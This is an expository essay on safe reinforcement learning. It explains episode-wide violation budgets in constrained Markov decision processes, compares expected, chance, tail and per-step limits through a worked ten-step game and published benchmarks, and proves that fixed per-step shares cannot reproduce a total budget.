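# Violation budgets that cover a whole episode, and why they cannot be divided among single steps

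## Hits, costs and budgets: the basic model

A violation budget limits the total harm allowed over one run of a learning agent's task, but it doesn't forbid any single event in that run. Many video games work the same way. A character can take a set number of hits, say three, and dies at the fourth, so a player can run through fire to fetch a key, take one hit and still finish the level. Violation budgets belong to safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that trains agents to do well at a task while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. Physical systems can have budgets of this kind too. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car, which can climb a steep hill as long as its total energy use before it reaches a charging station stays below what the battery holds.

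In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) learns by trial and error in an environment (the game, the road, or a simulation of either). At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns two numbers, a reward and a cost. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. The cost is never negative and records the harm done at that step, with a hit counting as a cost of 1. An episode is one complete run of the task, from a start state to an end or a time limit, and a policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it knows. The budget, B, is the total cost that the agent may incur over a whole episode, and the remaining budget is B minus the cost so far. For example, a character with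 B = 3 that has taken two hits has a remaining budget of 1.

The model keeps the cost separate from the reward instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each hit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, object that penalty weights need tuning and don't guarantee that the limit is kept. For the game character, a penalty of 5 makes every hit that brings in more than 5 worth taking, whether it is the first or the hundredth, and the limit of three appears nowhere in the problem.

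### The constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process is the standard model that keeps the main objective separate from the other costs. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives it a unified treatment. A single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and it minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed bounds. In safe reinforcement learning, the main objective is usually to maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost.

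The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, a number of steps n, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. It is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each pair of state and action also has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). Without the cost function and the budget, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

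Let rₜ and cₜ stand for the reward and the cost at step t, and add them up over the episode:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ and C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The problem is then to find the policy that

maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B,

where E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, still describe the model in these terms, as expected reward maximised under prescribed bounds on expected costs. There can be several cost functions, each with its own bound; hits need only one.

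Authors differ on three conventions, and each of them matters for counting hits.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "safety budget" for a bound on a sum of non-negative costs, so the remaining budget never grows during an episode. Yu and colleagues instead let their constraint signal run from −1 to 1, so a good stretch builds up a surplus that can offset later violations. A game with healing potions would need something like that, but non-negative costs are enough for counting hits.

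Many papers also discount costs. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so a late hit weighs less than an early one. This simplifies the mathematics of endless tasks, but the total is no longer a count of hits. The sums above use γ = 1.

The last difference is in the information a policy may use. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) allows all possible policies, including those that randomise or use the full history of the episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy more narrowly, as a map from the current state to probabilities over actions. This matters for an agent with a budget because the number of hits so far is always part of the history but not necessarily part of the state.

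### Four ways to state the limit

Altman's model limits the average of C, and other authors change only this constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui count seven formulations in common use, several of them closely related, but four kinds cover nearly all the work on violation budgets. The choice among them changes what an agent does and can also change the theory. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the agent has reached. This does not happen when the limit applies to each single run.

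The expected budget is Altman's line again:

E[C] ≤ B.

The average cost per episode is at most B, though a single episode may exceed B. Kushwaha and her co-authors treat this constraint as the field's default and name average violation rates and total resource use as typical cases. It also covers limits on visits to unsafe states, if each visit adds 1 to the cost.

The every-episode budget drops the average:

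P(C ≤ B) = 1.

No episode that has any chance of happening goes over B. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) has the closest published match to a count of hits. Its damage signal equals 0 or 1 at each step, and the sum over any trajectory must not exceed a "total damage budget". A budget of zero allows no damage at all. An earlier paper by much the same group, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), starts from the zero case and relaxes it to a finite number of unsafe events per trajectory. Sootla and his co-authors motivate the strict version with the example of landing an aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be good enough. They also point out that keeping the final total within B is the same as keeping the running total within B at every step,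 because costs are non-negative and the total can never fall.

Between the average and the absolute guarantee lie limits on the bad end of the distribution. One version caps the chance of going over:

P(C > B) ≤ δ.

A chance constraint requires that at most a share δ of episodes, say 5%, exceed the budget. If the first failure ends the episode, an episode can contain only one unit of cost, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure and a chance constraint becomes an expected budget. If hits can repeat, the two constraints differ, but the probability of at least one hit is still never larger than the expected number of hits. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of any hit can therefore guarantee it with an expected budget of 0.05, though this may be too cautious.

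The other version caps the tail cost, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst given share of episodes. For a share q, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula equivalent to

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q } ≤ B.

The average cost of the worst share q of episodes is at most B. In the formula, ν ends up equal to the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed ν. Chow and colleagues prefer this measure where rare losses can be large, because a chance constraint does not measure how far costs exceed its threshold.

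Suppose the character has B = 3, play continues after the fourth hit, and two policies each get through 95 episodes in 100 without a hit. In the other five, the first policy takes four hits per episode and the second takes twenty. The averages are 0.2 and 1 hits per episode, so both policies are well within the expected budget. Both exceed three hits in exactly 5% of episodes, so they satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 but violate the every-episode budget. The worst ten episodes in a hundred are the five bad ones and five clean ones, so the tail cost is 2 for the first policy and 10 for the second, and only the first meets a tail limit of 3 on the worst 10%.

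Per-step limits work differently, because they never add anything up:

cₜ ≤ dₜ at every step t, with probability one.

Under a per-step constraint, no step may cost more than its ceiling. Kushwaha and her co-authors cite motor torque limits in robot arms, where exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware beyond repair. The ceiling can be the same at every step or vary, as a speed limit does along a road. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) let it vary and assume that the agent learns each ceiling only when it reaches that step.

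Because the cost is either 0 or 1, a strict ceiling below 1 bans all hits, and a ceiling of 1 or more permits them all. A softer variant, which Wachi, Shen and Sui list separately, limits the expected cost at each step, E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ. With dₜ = 0.3, the agent may take a hit at step t in up to three out of ten episodes on average.

### The same three hits at different times

Consider two episodes of ten steps with three hits each. In one the hits fall in a row, in the other they lie apart:

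In a row: 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

Spread out: 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0

Most of the limits apply to policies rather than single episodes, so we can compare a policy that always produces the upper sequence with one that always produces the lower. Both have C = 3 in every episode, so their expected cost and tail cost are both 3, and their probability of exceeding B is zero if B is at least 3 and one otherwise. Whatever the budget, the two policies either both meet a given limit on the undiscounted total or both violate it.

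A constant per-step ceiling cannot separate the two sequences above, because a ceiling of 1 accepts both and a ceiling of 0 rejects both. It can separate hits by size. A ceiling of 1 accepts three hits of cost 1 but rejects a single hit of cost 3, which no limit on the total can do. To separate the two sequences, the ceilings have to differ between steps. Ceilings of 1 at steps 2, 5 and 8 and 0 elsewhere accept the spread-out hits and reject the run. Ceilings of 1 over the first five steps and 0 over the last five do the reverse, because the spread-out sequence has a hit at step 8. Both schedules only set which steps may contain a hit, so neither measures whether hits come close together.

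A designer may consider three hits in a row worse than three hits apart, perhaps because the character needs time to recover. The model can represent this, but the state then has to record whether the previous step brought a hit, and the cost function has to assign a higher cost, say 2, to a hit that directly follows another. Three hits in a row now cost 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, while three hits apart still cost 3, so a budget of 4 allows only the spread-out sequence. When only the total number of hits matters, as for the character with three hits to spare, the plain count is the right cost.

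### The ten-step game

The following small game is simple enough for exact calculation by hand.

An episode has ten steps. At each step a prize lies behind a hazard. The prize is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, independently of all the other prizes and of the agent's past actions. The agent sees the value and then chooses whether to take the prize or pass. If it takes the prize, it receives the value as reward and always incurs one hit. If it passes, it receives no reward and incurs no hit, and that prize does not come back. The agent knows the odds, the number of the current step and its own record of hits, and a policy may use all or part of this information. Rewards and costs are not discounted.

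The game is a constrained Markov decision process with n = 10, two actions and costs of 0 or 1. Its state consists of the step number and the prize on show. Only the prizes are random, so the agent fully controls its cost and any breach of the budget results from its policy. In most video games, hits also depend partly on luck.

The rule that the agent may take one hit per episode sets B = 1 but doesn't specify the kind of limit. An expected budget allows one hit per episode on average, while an every-episode budget allows at most one hit in every episode. A chance constraint allows two or more hits in up to a share δ of episodes, and a tail limit caps the average over the worst share of episodes at one hit. Per-step limits need ten ceilings, one for each step.

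The episode continues after a breach. If it ended at the second hit, the agent would lose the remaining prizes, which would add a penalty on top of the limit. The count would also stop at two, so it would not distinguish a policy that goes over by one from a policy that takes every prize. Suppose the prizes come up as 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, and the agent takes the two large ones. Its remaining budget goes from 1 to 0 at step 3 and to −1 at step 7, so it ends with a reward of 20 and a cost of 2, one hit over budget. An agent that took all ten prizes would end with a reward of 28, nine hits over budget.

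## The case for one allowance over the whole episode

In the ten-step game, the agent must take a hit to collect any prize, so an agent that may never take a hit earns nothing. An agent that may take one hit per episode can wait for the first large prize, take it and pass on everything afterwards. At least one large prize appears in about 65% of episodes (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so this policy earns about 6.5 on average and never exceeds the budget. If a single hit does no lasting damage, banning hits gives up that reward without preventing any harm that matters.

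The example generalizes. Suppose that the harm in an episode depends only on the total C, and that every total up to B is acceptable. A policy that avoids all hits also keeps C within B, so the policies that obey a ban are a subset of those that obey the budget. The best policy in the larger set earns at least as much as the best in the smaller one, and more whenever some hit is worth taking. The same reasoning applies to any rule that excludes a policy whose episodes all stay within B. The argument is hard to dispute once we grant its premises, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the rewards.

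The premise that every total up to B is acceptable does a lot of the work, because it makes hits within the budget free. With B = 3 and two hits so far, an agent near the end of the level will take a third hit for any reward, however small. That is fine for a character that loses nothing by finishing the level on its last health point. It's less fine for a warehouse robot that chips the paint off a shelf each time it brushes past. In that case the designer can charge a fixed price p for each hit and keep the budget as well:

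maximise E[R] − p · E[C] subject to C ≤ B in every episode.

In the ten-step game with a penalty of p = 2, the agent takes only large prizes, even if it reaches the last step without having used its one allowed hit. If the hundredth scratch is no worse than the first, B has no natural value, and a penalty per scratch alone describes the harm better. A budget fits best where something fails at a certain total, as when the character dies or the battery runs out.

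### Crowd-written budgets in HazardWorld

People have little trouble stating limits of this kind in ordinary language. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers wrote safety rules for an agent that collects objects on a map with lava, water and grass. Each worker who wrote a budget rule read that one dangerous block causes "wear and tear", so a friend could stand on it only a given number of times, from 0 to 5. The worker then had to tell the friend about this limit. One worker wrote that lava hurts a lot but that special shoes make it possible to walk on it "only up to 5 times". Another wrote, "You can get in lava, but only once."

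The resulting benchmark, HazardWorld, has 984 such texts for its grid maps and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Besides budgets, they include minimum distances from a hazard and rules that make one block dangerous after the agent has touched another. Each grid map is 13 by 13 cells, and the agent sees the 7 by 7 area around it. In training, a ball is worth 1, a box 2 and a key 3, and each step onto the block named in the rule adds a cost of 1.

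To follow a budget rule, the agent has to know which cells the rule covers and how many steps on them it permits. Yang and his co-authors trained a separate component, the constraint interpreter, to predict both. One part combines the sentence with the agent's view and produces a grid of the same size as the view, with a 1 on every cell it classifies as forbidden and a 0 elsewhere. Another part takes only the sentence and outputs the permitted number of steps. Both learned from records of an agent that moved at random, with the correct grid and number supplied as labels.

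The policy then receives the view, the grid of forbidden cells and a budget grid. On each forbidden cell, the budget grid holds the number of hits so far minus the predicted allowance, which is the remaining budget with the sign reversed. With an allowance of 5 and two steps already taken on lava, every visible lava cell carries the value −3. A value of 0 means the allowance is used up, and a positive value is the number of hits beyond it. During the final evaluation the environment gave no cost signal, so the system counted a hit whenever the agent moved onto a cell that the interpreter had marked as forbidden. It would therefore not count steps onto lava cells that the interpreter missed.

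The evaluation used new maps, 197 texts the interpreter had not seen, and a key worth −3 instead of 3, so the agent had to learn a different task under familiar kinds of rules. On the grid maps, the agent earned more than the comparison agents and exceeded the allowances by less. Yang and colleagues report rewards up to 11 times higher and violations up to 1.8 times lower, but they describe the benchmark as far from solved.

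Their measure of violations is also more lenient than the sentences. It takes the average cost over episodes, subtracts the allowance and counts any negative result as zero. If the rule allows five steps on lava, an agent that takes ten steps in half of its episodes and none in the rest scores zero, although the shoes would wear through in half of the episodes. The worker's sentence describes an every-episode budget, while the training and the score use an expected budget.

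### When hits can share one allowance

A total is the right measure of harm only if the harms add up, each hit is as bad as any other, no single hit is fatal, and the timing of the hits doesn't matter. Whoever bears the harm should also gain from it or have accepted it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Adding up violations doesn't work when the harm from one depends on where the others occurred. For example, if two cars each have two separate brake circuits and can still stop after losing one, a fleet manager who allows two failures in total treats one failure in each car the same as two failures in one car. Only the second case leaves a car without brakes. The solution is to pool failures within each car but not across cars, with a budget of 1 per car.

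More severe hits should have higher costs. HASARD, a 2025 benchmark built on the Doom game engine, assigns a higher cost to a fall from a greater height, for example. But to add up weighted costs, the designer must decide how many minor injuries equal a severe one. If a broken leg costs 25 and a scratch costs 1, a budget of 25 permits one broken leg or 25 scratches, and the designer has to regard these as equally acceptable. Averaging over episodes creates a similar problem, because a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred has the same average as a cost of 1 in every episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects to the expected total because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. A designer who doesn't accept any number of scratches as equal to a broken leg can set separate budgets, such as 25 scratches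 and no broken legs.

When a single violation is fatal, there is no allowance to pool across the episode. One of the HazardWorld texts reads, "You cannot step on the lava block at all. You will die otherwise." The budget there is zero, which amounts to a ban. Whether lava is fatal depends on the rules of the game, and HASARD includes both fatal and non-fatal lava.

### Lava under soft and hard rules in HASARD

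In the HASARD environment Volcanic Venture, the agent moves between platforms above lava. Under the soft setting, lava drains the agent's health, but the agent can carry on. The default budget is a cost of 50 per episode. The platforms stand still on level 1, change their layout at intervals on level 2, and also sway on level 3. The table gives each method's average reward and cost per episode at the end of training under the soft setting, over five runs of 500 million steps.

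| Training method | Level 1: reward / cost | Level 2: reward / cost | Level 3: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores costs | 51.6 / 172.9 | 38.3 / 186.4 | 42.2 / 347.8 |
| PPOCost, which subtracts costs from the reward | 30.7 / 5.4 | 21.1 / 3.9 | 10.6 / 14.8 |
| PPOLag, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 42.4 / 52.0 | 26.1 / 53.1 | 22.8 / 52.5 |
| P3O, which penalises cost above the budget | 43.6 / 46.1 | 32.4 / 45.9 | 24.9 / 49.8 |

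On level 1, P3O earned 84% of PPO's reward and incurred 27% of PPO's cost. PPOCost used only about a tenth of the budget, and its reward was 13 points lower. On level 3, P3O earned more than twice as much reward as PPOCost. The agents that used more of their allowance earned more, which fits the argument for a total, but the methods also differ in other ways. A cleaner comparison uses PPOLag alone, trained on level 1 under budgets of 25, 50 and 75. Its reward was lower under tighter budgets. In some HASARD environments, the change in reward was disproportionate to the change in budget.

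Extra contact with lava also seems to add less reward as the total rises. On level 1, each extra unit of cost goes with about 0.32 more reward between PPOCost and P3O, but only about 0.06 between P3O and PPO. An agent that ignores costs therefore takes most of its damage for very little extra reward.

Under the hard setting, contact with lava ends the episode, and the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. An allowance of 50 is therefore of no use to it, and a policy that crosses lava for a bonus under soft rules may be a poor one under hard rules even without a limit. Costs under the two settings are also not comparable. A reckless agent that dies at its first contact has little time to accumulate cost, so its total can be low even if it often dies. The share of episodes that end in lava is a better measure under hard rules. Accidents with real machines are often closer to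 the hard setting, which is one reason some designers want limits at every step.

A single budget is awkward when some violations are fatal and others are not. In Armament Burden, another HASARD environment, the agent collects and delivers weapons, and it incurs a cost when it carries too much. Level 3 adds lethal acid pits, and falling into one incurs a high cost. The same budget B covers both overloading and falls, so it permits a fatal fall if the fall costs less than B. To rule this out, falls need either a cost above B or a separate budget.

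### Timing and the bearer of the harm

When hits come close together, a body or a machine may not recover between them. Eckel and colleagues propose measuring this by the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost. In the earlier pair of ten-step episodes with three hits each, this measure is 3 when the hits come in a row and 1 when they are apart. The order of steps can matter too. One HazardWorld text forbids walking on water after walking on grass. Counting steps on each block can't express this rule, because an agent that steps once on grass and then once on water breaks it, while one that takes the same steps in reverse order does not. Recording whether the agent has touched grass makes the rule expressible, because each later step on water then carries a cost, and these costs can again be added up.

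Timing may also affect the reward without affecting the harm. In Armament Burden, an overloaded agent moves more slowly, so carrying too much early wastes more time than doing so near the end. This is not a reason to reject a total budget, because the environment already imposes the slowdown and the agent learns to avoid it to earn more reward.

The last condition is that whoever uses the allowance must have the right to use it. A player who runs through fire to get a key takes the damage and gets the key. In Collateral Damage, another HASARD environment, the agent earns reward by firing at hostile units and incurs a cost when it harms neutral ones. The default budget is 5. PPO incurred an average cost of 41 on level 1, and the methods that aimed at the budget came close to it. Mathematically, this is the same problem as the lava, and the difference in who is harmed hardly matters when the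 bystanders are simulated. With real bystanders, the agent's operator would collect the reward from five units of harm to people who had no say in it. Even an accurate total would not by itself give the operator the right to use it up.

A defender of pooling can reply that people often accept shared risks. Most residents of a town travel by road and face some danger from traffic, yet few would want to ban cars. If every household receives deliveries and every pedestrian runs the same small risk of being bumped by a delivery robot, they might all agree in advance to a budget of a few bumps a month. I think this reply succeeds where gains and risks are spread this evenly, but a limit on the total doesn't ensure that they are. The robot could stay within its budget while taking a short cut down one narrow street and bumping only the people who live there. The budget would then also need a limit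 for each street or each person.

### Where the number comes from

Health points give the clearest budgets. A character that dies at the fourth hit has B = 3, and nobody has to judge how much harm is tolerable. But the budget also depends on how many hits the character has taken before the episode starts. If it has already taken two, the right budget is 1, and a policy trained with a budget of 3 will take too many risks. A battery also gives a clear budget, because its capacity is measurable.

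Wear sets a less definite limit. The numbers in HazardWorld came with the workers' prompts and were not based on real shoes. Suppose real shoes fail by the sixth step on lava in one case out of a hundred, and by the seventh in one case out of ten. The choice between a budget of five, six or seven steps then depends on how much risk the designer accepts, which cannot be determined by inspecting the shoes.

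A budget for exposure to radiation or a toxic chemical also has to specify the period it covers. If exposure accumulates in the body over years, the budget for one working day has to be a share of a total set for that longer period, because a fresh allowance every day would let the total grow without limit. The same problem arises with learning agents, since a budget for one episode in deployment does not settle how much harm is acceptable over the many episodes of training.

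Benchmarks often set the budget by convention. HASARD sets its default budgets by experiment, so that the tasks are hard but leave some margin for error. Such a budget measures difficulty for the algorithm, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but it is not based on how much harm anyone could tolerate.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) uses a single threshold of 25 for eight simulated robot tasks, although their costs have different units. One task adds a fixed amount for each step above a speed limit, another adds more the higher the robot rises above a ceiling, and a third uses the square of how far a foot enters a hazard zone. A total of 25 therefore represents a different amount of harm in each task.

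On some tasks the threshold has no effect. PPO ignores costs, yet it finished training within the budget at the easiest level of two tasks, one where a humanoid has to stay low and one where a walker has to avoid hazard zones. Tomilin and colleagues also count how often each method earns the highest reward among those that stay under 25. PPO came first on one of the eight tasks at the easiest level and on one at the middle level, because the budget was too loose to require a safety mechanism. Whether a budget is loose can also depend on the learning algorithm. On the humanoid task, SAC, which also ignores costs, exceeded the threshold that PPO stayed under.

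A conventional budget can also be too tight. When Tomilin and his co-authors trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. We can judge whether the tighter budget was worth the lost reward only if we know how much harm those ten units of cost represent.

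## Why the budget cannot be divided among the steps in advance

Dividing an episode's budget into a limit for each step would be convenient because the agent could then check each decision separately. A budget of one hit over ten steps, for example, would become a tenth of a hit per step. The survey by Wachi and colleagues describes single-step limits as easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, add that an algorithm can often solve a one-step constraint with an exact formula.

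No division of the budget into per-step shares permits the same behaviour as the total if the shares are fixed before the episode and ignore what happens during it. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) makes a broader claim, without proof, that if an agent can tolerate some violations over an episode, it is "infeasible to allocate" them to individual moments. Its example is a video game whose player can withstand a certain number of attacks. The claim is too strong in this form, because anyone can write down a number for each step so that the numbers add up to the budget.

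### The claim and its proof

Let d₁, d₂, …, dₙ be the shares, with the rule that cₜ ≤ dₜ at every step. If the shares add up to B or less, an agent that keeps to each of them has

C = c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ B,

so it also keeps to the budget. This half of the argument is easy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, give a version for tasks without an end, where later costs count for less. If the expected cost is at most (1 − γ)d in every state the agent visits, the expected discounted total is at most d, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the share is 0.25 per step. Zhang and the other authors call this condition sufficient but not necessary.

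Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of one hit. The budget permits a hit at either step, but not at both. If we divide the budget into fixed shares, d₁ for step 1 and d₂ for step 2, then permitting a hit at step 1 requires d₁ ≥ 1, and permitting one at step 2 requires d₂ ≥ 1. But if both shares are at least 1, the agent may take two hits. Any fixed shares therefore either forbid an episode that the budget permits or permit one that it forbids.

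The same argument works for n steps if a hit is possible at each one and B is a whole number from 1 to n − 1. For every step, some episode within the budget has a hit at that step, so every share must be at least 1. The shares then permit n hits, which is more than B. The only exceptions are a budget of zero, which is equivalent to a share of zero at every step, and a budget of n or more, which the agent can't exceed.

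Measuring violations in smaller units doesn't help. If the violation at a step can be any size up to B, the agent may use the whole budget at any one step, so each step's share must be at least B. The shares for n steps then permit a total of at least n times B.

The literature seems to disagree about which kind of limit is more general. Sun and colleagues say that it is the total, because a designer can turn any per-step limit into one: count each breach of the limit as a cost of 1 and set the budget to zero. The survey by Wachi and colleagues instead treats per-step limits as the more general kind. The two conversions are compatible, because Sun and his co-authors change the cost function, while the survey changes the threshold. Without discounting, its threshold for an every-episode budget is

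bₜ = B − (c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁),

which is the remaining budget. The total stays within B exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step.

Each threshold depends on what has already happened in the episode. In the ten-step game, b₅ is 1 if the agent has taken no hit in the first four steps and 0 if it has taken one, so nobody can set it in advance. The thresholds also don't have to add up to the budget. An agent that never takes a hit has a threshold of 1 at all ten steps, which adds up to ten hits when the budget allows only one. Wachi and colleagues proved the same conversion in an earlier paper on safe exploration, for thresholds that the agent learns only as it goes along. The conversion is correct and useful, but it checks the whole budget at every step instead of dividing it among the steps.

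### Fixed shares in the ten-step game

The proof shows that per-step shares and a total for the whole episode permit different behaviour, but not how much this difference reduces the reward. In the ten-step game, the reduction depends on how the designer divides the single hit among the steps.

An even division gives each step a tenth of a hit. No step has enough for a whole hit, so the agent earns nothing. The same happens with a budget of nine hits for ten steps, because each step's share is 0.9, which allows no more hits than a share of zero. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove more generally that, under a strict budget, the best achievable reward can drop suddenly when the budget shrinks by a tiny amount.

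The designer can instead give the whole hit to one step, say step 4. The agent then takes whatever prize appears there, which is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. Any other step would give the same average, because all ten have the same odds.

A third way to divide the budget is to let the agent take the prize shown at each step with probability 0.1, whatever its value. The agent again takes one hit per episode on average and earns 10 × 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.9. But the number of hits now varies, and the chance of two or more is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 26.4%.

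| Rule | Average reward | Average hits | Episodes with more than one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.1 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ceiling of 1 at one named step, 0 elsewhere | 1.9 | 1 | 0% |
| Take any prize with probability 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 | 26.4% |
| Take the first large prize, then pass | 6.5 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Take every large prize | 10 | 1 | 26.4% |

The last two rules don't divide the hit. Taking the first large prize earns more than three times as much as having the designer name a step in advance, although it takes fewer hits on average and never exceeds the budget. It earns more because the agent can see each prize before deciding whether to take it.

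To separate this cause from the indivisibility of a hit, we can let the agent take a tenth of a prize for a tenth of a hit. Under the even division, it then takes a tenth of every prize, which raises its reward from 0 to 1.9 but leaves most of the gap to 6.5. An electric car with an equal share of its battery for every kilometre would have the same problem. Energy is divisible, but the car would still stop on the first steep hill, even if it had saved plenty of energy on the flat.

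Letting the agent save its unused shares helps only a little. If it receives a tenth of a hit at each step and can carry it forward, it has a whole hit only at step 10 and again earns 1.9. If the whole hit arrives at step 6, the agent has five steps in which to wait for a large prize and can earn about 4.1. If it arrives at step 1, the rule is the same as the episode budget.

There is a formal argument for equal shares when each share is a probability of failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides a total risk α among K steps, where αₖ limits the chance that step k fails if no earlier step has failed. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then at least the product of the factors 1 − αₖ, which is largest when the shares are equal. However, the advantage can be small. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, equal shares guarantee a 90.4% chance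 of success, while giving the whole risk to one step guarantees 90%. According to the paper, an unequal division may also perform better in practice if some steps are much harder than others, even though it guarantees less.

### When fixed shares lose nothing, and when they lose everything

If the agent knew all ten prizes at the start, fixed shares would be harmless. Suppose the only large prizes are at steps 3 and 7. The designer could give the hit to step 3, and the agent would earn 10, the most any policy could earn with one hit. More generally, if nothing is random, the best plan uses a known amount of the budget at each step, and the designer can set the shares to those amounts. But the designer needs the plan to set these shares, so they can't help anyone find it.

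Finding the best plan can also be difficult. When every hit costs 1, the agent takes the B best prizes. When costs differ, the task becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Suppose the budget is 10, one prize is worth 7 at a cost of 6, and two others are worth 5 each at a cost of 5. The prize worth 7 offers the most reward in total and per unit of cost, but an agent that takes it has only 4 left in its budget, too little for either of the others. The best plan is to leave it and take the other two for a total reward of 10. McMahan and Zhu prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This holds even if all costs and rewards are known and the agent must fix its actions in advance.

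Fixed shares do worst when chance determines how much of the budget a step uses, unlike in the ten-step game. McMahan and Zhu give an example with two steps and a budget of B. The first step uses either B or 0, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can use B to get a reward of x. An agent that remembers how much the first step used takes the reward only if that amount was 0, so it gets x/2 on average and never exceeds the budget. Fixed shares must reserve all of B for the first step, because that step may use all of it, and they can't release the reserve when the step uses 0. Nothing is left for the second step, so the agent gets no reward however large x is.

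In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) object to this kind of transfer between steps because, under a limit on the total, steps with small violations can offset a step with a very large one. This is a good reason to prefer limits at each step for a robot that must never hit an obstacle. It doesn't apply to the character with hits to spare, because the purpose of its budget is to let it save a hit early and use it later.

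### Dividing the average

The most serious challenge to the claim comes from expected budgets, because averages can be added up:

E[C] = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + … + E[cₙ].

A policy's average number of hits per episode is the sum of its averages at each step. If that total is within an expected budget, the per-step averages give a way to divide the budget among the steps. No single hit has to be split, because an average of 0.1 at a step means a whole hit in one episode out of ten.

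In the ten-step game, dividing the average evenly among the steps loses nothing, whereas the agent earned 0 when the hit itself was divided evenly. An agent that takes every large prize averages 0.1 hits at each step, so a cap of 0.1 on each step's average permits this policy. It earns 10, and no policy that averages one hit per episode can earn more, because no hit brings in more than 10.

The cap has to apply to the average over all the prizes that might appear at the step. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, because they limit the expected cost separately in each state, and the state includes the prize that has appeared. With a limit of 0.1 in each state, the agent may take a large prize only one time in ten, and its best reward falls back to 1.9.

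The even division also owes its success to the fact that all ten steps have the same odds. Suppose instead that the first five steps offer only prizes worth 1, while each of the last five offers a prize worth 10 with probability 0.2 and a prize worth 1 otherwise. There is still one large prize per episode on average. The best policy under an average of one hit passes on the first five prizes, takes every large prize after that and earns 5 × 0.2 × 10 = 10. An even cap of 0.1 gives different results:

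- In the first five steps, the agent may take each prize one time in ten, and it earns 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.
- In the last five steps, it may take only half of the large prizes, and it earns 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

The total is 5.5, a little over half of what the agent could earn with the same average number of hits. The right caps are 0 for the first five steps and 0.2 for the last five, but a designer can find them only by working out which prizes the agent should take, which is the problem the caps were meant to simplify. Knowing that one large prize appears per episode isn't enough, since this is true of both versions of the game.

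Finding the right caps by gradual improvement would require solving the original problem with the undivided budget. A designer could start with even caps and shift hits between steps whenever doing so raised the reward. In the changed game, moving 0.1 hits from step 2 to step 7 gives up a reward of 0.1 to gain 1. The caps would be right once no such move raised the reward, and the designer would have solved the original problem by then.

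Wachi and colleagues state in their survey that a designer can always transform an expected budget into caps on the average at each step. Their proof sets each cap equal to the average remaining budget under a given policy, so a different policy gets different caps. If the caps must be the same for all policies, the earlier two-step argument applies. Suppose one policy always takes a hit at step 1 and another always takes a hit at step 2, so each has an average total of 1. Caps that permit both policies also permit a policy that takes both hits, for a total of 2.

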